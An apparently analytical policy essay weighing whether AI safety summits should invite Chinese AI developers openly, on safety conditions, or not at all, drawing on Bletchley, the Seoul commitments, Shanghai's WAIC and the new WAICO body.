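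Truss added that no reasonable person would expect China to keep to anything agreed at such a summit. Air Street Press, the publication of a technology investment firm, also made this case, arguing that China's AI rules mainly served political control, that China was still violating its commitments to the World Trade Organization, and that democracies should first agree among themselves.

In one of its examples, Chinese company delegates at the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, reportedly had to take their phones into the voting booth to prove that they had voted as instructed. If the account is accurate, a host that invites a Chinese developer may sometimes be inviting a second representative of the Chinese government.

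Security was another concern. The invitation became public soon after news that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for Beijing. Truss also cited Britain's decision to remove Huawei from its 5G network. Camrose replied that the summit would discuss safety, not technical advances, which Britain would want to share only with allies. That is a good answer for a general session, but it is less convincing for a meeting about how to test whether a model can help with biological weapons, where officials might reveal what they can and cannot detect.

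A host can deal with this by holding smaller meetings for sensitive subjects, as Garfinkel and Heim suggested. Such meetings would also help with a problem raised by the legal scholar Anu Bradford (2023), who warned that a summit without China would have limited impact, but that one with China could not properly address governments' use of AI for domestic surveillance.

Excluding a company from the whole summit would do little to limit the use of its models. Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, during the Shanghai conference in July 2026, according to AP. People in Europe can use such a model whether or not its developer attends summits. Inviting only like-minded companies doesn't guarantee good conduct either, since several of the developers that agreed at Bletchley to government testing were slow to allow it.

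### What Britain's compromise settled

Britain gave both camps something, as China attended and signed the Bletchley Declaration but the testing agreement was only for like-minded governments and companies. In his closing remarks, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) said that both those who had opposed inviting China and those who had thought an agreement impossible were wrong.

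Sunak was right that China would sign. But Truss had predicted that China would not keep its word, and the declaration can't test that prediction because a non-binding statement about cooperation is so hard to break. Sunak's side also lacks evidence, since nobody has shown that Alibaba or Tencent became more careful after going to Bletchley.

The compromise is better evidence on whether a lesser role drives a guest away. Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023) observed just beforehand that China seemed to be keeping open the option of withdrawing, particularly after the United States had tightened its controls on AI chips. China came anyway, and its vice minister attended the second-day meeting that Britain did not acknowledge. When reporters asked why he had not appeared in public, his ministry referred them to the British organisers (Kontan's *China Took Part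 in Leaders' AI Meeting*). This is only one case, and the guest was a government rather than a company, but China evidently preferred attending on awkward terms to not attending.

### The case for conditions

No one in the British dispute clearly argued for conditional invitations. The government did write in its foreign policy review that cooperation with China "will depend on the choices China makes", as Chatham House noted, but Alibaba and Tencent got places at Bletchley without having to pass any known safety test.

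The argument for conditions is that a company has little reason to do expensive safety work if it can get the same standing without it. An open invitation may bring everyone to the summit, but it leaves the host with nothing to withhold from a company that ignores the commitments it signed there.

The closest thing to a worked-out defence is Graylin's, though it concerns a different reward. He proposes that the United States remove a few Chinese companies from its restricted lists on a trial basis, with conditions. He would judge the arrangement by whether it improves on the status quo and lets outsiders verify something they couldn't before. It would not require trust, and his precedent is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed while expecting to remain adversaries.

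A condition on summit seats would pass Graylin's test if it led a company to publish a safety framework or independent test results that it would otherwise keep private. But a seat would be a much smaller reward than removal from an American sanctions list, so a host could expect much less in return.

### AI Now's objection applies to every company

A more basic criticism is that summits give companies from any country too much credit for voluntary promises. Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026) argued this in *The India AI Impact Summit 2026*, written for the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies. They wrote that lending legitimacy to voluntary regimes can create an "illusion of progress" while companies carry on as before. They also noted that chief executives attend the summits but ignore other international forums, and asked whether civil society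 groups should take part at all.

If this objection is right, giving OpenAI an unconditional seat is as much of a mistake as giving one to Zhipu. A condition would partly meet the objection because companies would have to do something for the recognition. But it could also make matters worse, because a host that has checked a company's documents endorses it more convincingly than one that merely invited it, and a government might cite the check as a reason not to legislate.

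The best reply is to be open about how little a pass means. Reviewers could publish the items a company failed and list what they did not examine, and the host could state that passing does not show that a model is safe. Voluntary commitments also haven't prevented legislation everywhere. California adopted SB 53, its law on frontier developers, the year after the Seoul summit. The state might have acted sooner or gone further without the commitments, but that is hard to know.

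Deshmukh and colleagues also complain that the Seoul commitments address a narrow set of future risks and largely neglect present ones, such as those to workers and to children online. A condition based on the Seoul text would have the same gap. A host could add requirements on present risks, but each one would give companies another reason to stay away and reviewers more to check.

### Is Shanghai a good enough alternative?

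Conditions would be useless if Chinese companies could get the same standing elsewhere without them, and the most obvious alternative is WAIC in Shanghai. More than 1,100 companies took part in July 2026. Xi Jinping gave the opening speech, his first at the conference, and the audience included the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations, and 432 foreign speakers.

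Chinese developers used the occasion to promote themselves. MiniMax exhibited its M3 model, and the chief executive of SenseTime, an AI software company, told the Global Times that Xi's speech had inspired him and that he wanted to take his products to more countries. Some Western customers also attended. *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) quotes a BMW representative who said his company already used the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek.

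For most of the 1,100 companies, however, WAIC probably brought publicity and sales contacts but little recognition from foreign governments. The leaders were speaking in a separate building across the street from the stands. Samm Sacks, one of the specialists in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, found Moonshot's stand rather bare. The company was offering visitors the chance to win free use of its model if they followed it on social media.

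The day before the conference opened, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. They included China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Brazil. At WAIC, Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of China's earlier proposals and said that every nation needed a seat at the table, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

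The Russian analyst Anna Sytnik (2026), in *Интеллектуальное большинство*, an article for the newspaper Kommersant, explains how WAICO works:

- Any state can join, and each member has one vote on the council.
- The council decides by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority.
- It covers only civilian uses of AI.
- It can accept money from companies if the council approves, with no limit on one donor's share and no compulsory public register of donations.

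By 12 August, China's foreign minister was speaking of 38 founding members. None belonged to the G7 or the EU.

Companies can't join WAICO because its members are states. A company could benefit indirectly by funding a project, supplying a training programme or meeting officials from countries that want cheap AI. Indonesia, one of Zhipu's target markets, is a founding member. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, wrote for DigiChina that WAICO was a way of steering developing countries towards Chinese AI products. She would not be convinced that it was gaining real support until a broader range of countries joined. She noted that China's earlier efforts to set up organisations for governing technology had not been very successful, but she found this offer more attractive than most. *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*, an opinion article in The Business Times, argued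 that WAICO could shape how the world uses AI without having any authority.

Together, WAIC and WAICO reach the Chinese leadership, many governments in Asia, Africa and Latin America, and some Western researchers and businesses. They can't offer a Chinese company much of an endorsement from a Western government, although a few Western officials may have been among the delegations at WAIC.

A popular conference in Shanghai does not by itself weaken a condition for attending one in Geneva, because a company can attend both. The effect depends mainly on how much the two audiences overlap. Suppose a company values a place in Geneva at 4. If the two events bring recognition from entirely different people, a company that misses Geneva loses all 4, however good Shanghai is. If half of Geneva's value comes from meeting people who would also be in Shanghai, the company loses only 2.

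The overlap is large for a company that mainly wants to sell to governments in Southeast Asia, so a condition would have little effect on it. The overlap is smaller for a company that wants European customers or a hearing from European regulators. Shanghai therefore weakens conditions without making them useless, and they are weakest when they require work that costs a company a lot.

### Does contact alone change conduct?

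The AIIA commitments closely resemble the Seoul text, which supporters of open invitations can cite in their favor. But the British government had published the Seoul commitments online, so the Chinese drafters could have borrowed from them without anyone attending a summit. The drafters also left out the promise to stop if a model proved too dangerous, which could have burdened companies the most.

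The compliance record is discouraging. All three Chinese signatories missed their deadline, and Alibaba and Tencent never signed, although both attended the Bletchley summit. Two days at a summit is not much contact, but American companies have had far more contact with safety institutes and have still weakened some of their promises. Contact alone does not seem to be enough to make any company do costly safety work.

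Official Chinese thinking has changed more. Paul Triolo reported that a leading safety researcher at WAIC joked that Xi's comments on safety "could have been written by me". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, wrote for DigiChina that the comments were Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. She was unsure whether Xi meant the same thing by the term as foreign safety researchers do.

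Summits probably did not cause this change. In the same forum, Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, attributed it mainly to progress in Chinese models. Officials could treat the dangers as distant while the models lagged behind, but the models are now close to the frontier. She also thought that China needed to engage with international concerns to be seen as a leader. Summits are one place where Chinese officials hear those concerns, so they may have helped a little, but on her account much of the change would have happened anyway.

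Contact with Chinese companies can help officials respond when a Chinese model causes harm, even if it changes nothing beforehand. A host can keep most of this benefit by leaving general attendance open and setting conditions only for speaking slots and closed sessions.

### Would Beijing treat a condition as exclusion?

Beijing's official statements could support either reaction. In the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs opposed "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to obstruct other countries' development of AI. It also called for a testing and assessment system based on risk levels. *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), delivered in Shanghai, called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI under human control, then immediately objected to "overstretching" national security in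 AI.

A host could defend a condition about dangerous misuse almost entirely in these terms. This would be harder if the host cited national security or applied the condition only to Chinese companies. In June 2026 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that China wanted an "open, equal, fair and non-discriminatory environment" for AI development (China Daily, 2026). Applying the same rules to all companies is the natural response to that demand.

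Even identical rules may not be enough. A rule requiring both a Seoul signature and a published framework would have shut out every Chinese developer in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, and a Chinese official could fairly call the resulting session an exclusive group. The host could reduce this problem by accepting an equivalent Chinese pledge in place of the Seoul signature, as long as the company also published thresholds and said what it would do if a model crossed them. This would be consistent with an initiative on AI agents, released around WAIC, in which China asked for respect for "diverse governance models".

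Chinese state media might complain whatever the host did. Before Bletchley, Global Times' *UK inviting China to AI summit shows Beijing's indispensable significance* quoted a Chinese security expert on reports that Britain might bar Chinese officials from half of the summit. He accused like-minded countries of following the United States in forming a "small circle". After the summit, Chinese media quoted experts who said that a future model for managing AI risks was taking shape with China's participation, according to Asia Pacific Initiative's *How AI fits into China's raft of global initiatives* (2023). Beijing can evidently object to the terms of an invitation and still use it to its advantage.

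A mild condition in Geneva would probably get a similar response, with some complaints and a few companies attending the open sessions. But this is less certain than it was in 2023. Beijing now has its own organisation to promote, and reportedly more control over which executives travel. If it wanted to protest, it could keep every company at home, including those willing to meet the condition.

### The risk of two separate blocs

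Keeping Chinese companies out, or setting conditions they won't accept, could contribute to a wider split over AI. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the G7 discussed giving "trusted partners" access to leading American models, while China's foreign minister invited all countries to join what became WAICO. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told AP that WAICO could be seen as China's answer to Pax Silica, the US-led alliance on AI supply chains.

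Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and WAICO in July, which WAICO's rules allow. According to Sytnik, however, Washington drafted a warning that countries joining the rival Chinese system might lose their place in the American coalition. The warning was still a draft when she wrote. If the United States acted on it, smaller countries might have to choose a side, and a company's good reputation in one bloc could count against it in the other.

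The more realistic danger for safety is that each bloc develops its own tests and doesn't recognise the other's. A Chinese developer that failed a review in Geneva might then obtain an easier certificate in Shanghai. This would matter far more than losing a speaking slot in Geneva. WAICO intends to help coordinate technical standards, but Sytnik notes that its founding agreement does not provide for a permanent independent body of scientific experts.

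Graylin recommends that Western countries engage with WAICO, for example as observers or in technical work on evaluation, and that both sides recognise results from shared tests. A summit host could start by accepting a test from either side if the method was public and other evaluators could repeat it. China might find this hard to oppose, since its ambassador in Washington invited even the United States to join WAICO in November 2026, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*.

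### What evidence would favour each policy?

Much of this disagreement is about facts, so future summits could show who is right. The most useful evidence would be what companies do, because almost every government and company already says it supports safe AI.

| Policy | What would favour it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Invite without conditions | Companies that attend start sharing test results, and similar companies that stay away do not | Companies attend several summits and their safety practices stay the same |
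| Invite on conditions | Zhipu publishes a framework, or Moonshot signs and publishes one, after a host announces the rule and before its deadline | Chinese companies that could easily meet the rule withdraw from the whole summit |
| Keep them out | A Chinese guest misuses sensitive information from a session, or a closed group makes stricter promises and keeps them | A closed group breaks its promises too, while excluded companies do less testing than before |

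The Geneva summit will take place in June 2027, and WAIC usually follows in July, so it should be possible to compare them. If Switzerland set a condition for better seats and a Chinese developer ignored it, but sent its chief executive to meet ministers in Shanghai a few weeks later, the developer might prefer WAIC, or it might have been unable to get permission to travel to Geneva. Developers that sent someone to Geneva's open sessions would help to separate these explanations. If they came but did not try to qualify for the better seats, travel restrictions would be an unlikely explanation, and they probably decided the seats were not worth the work.
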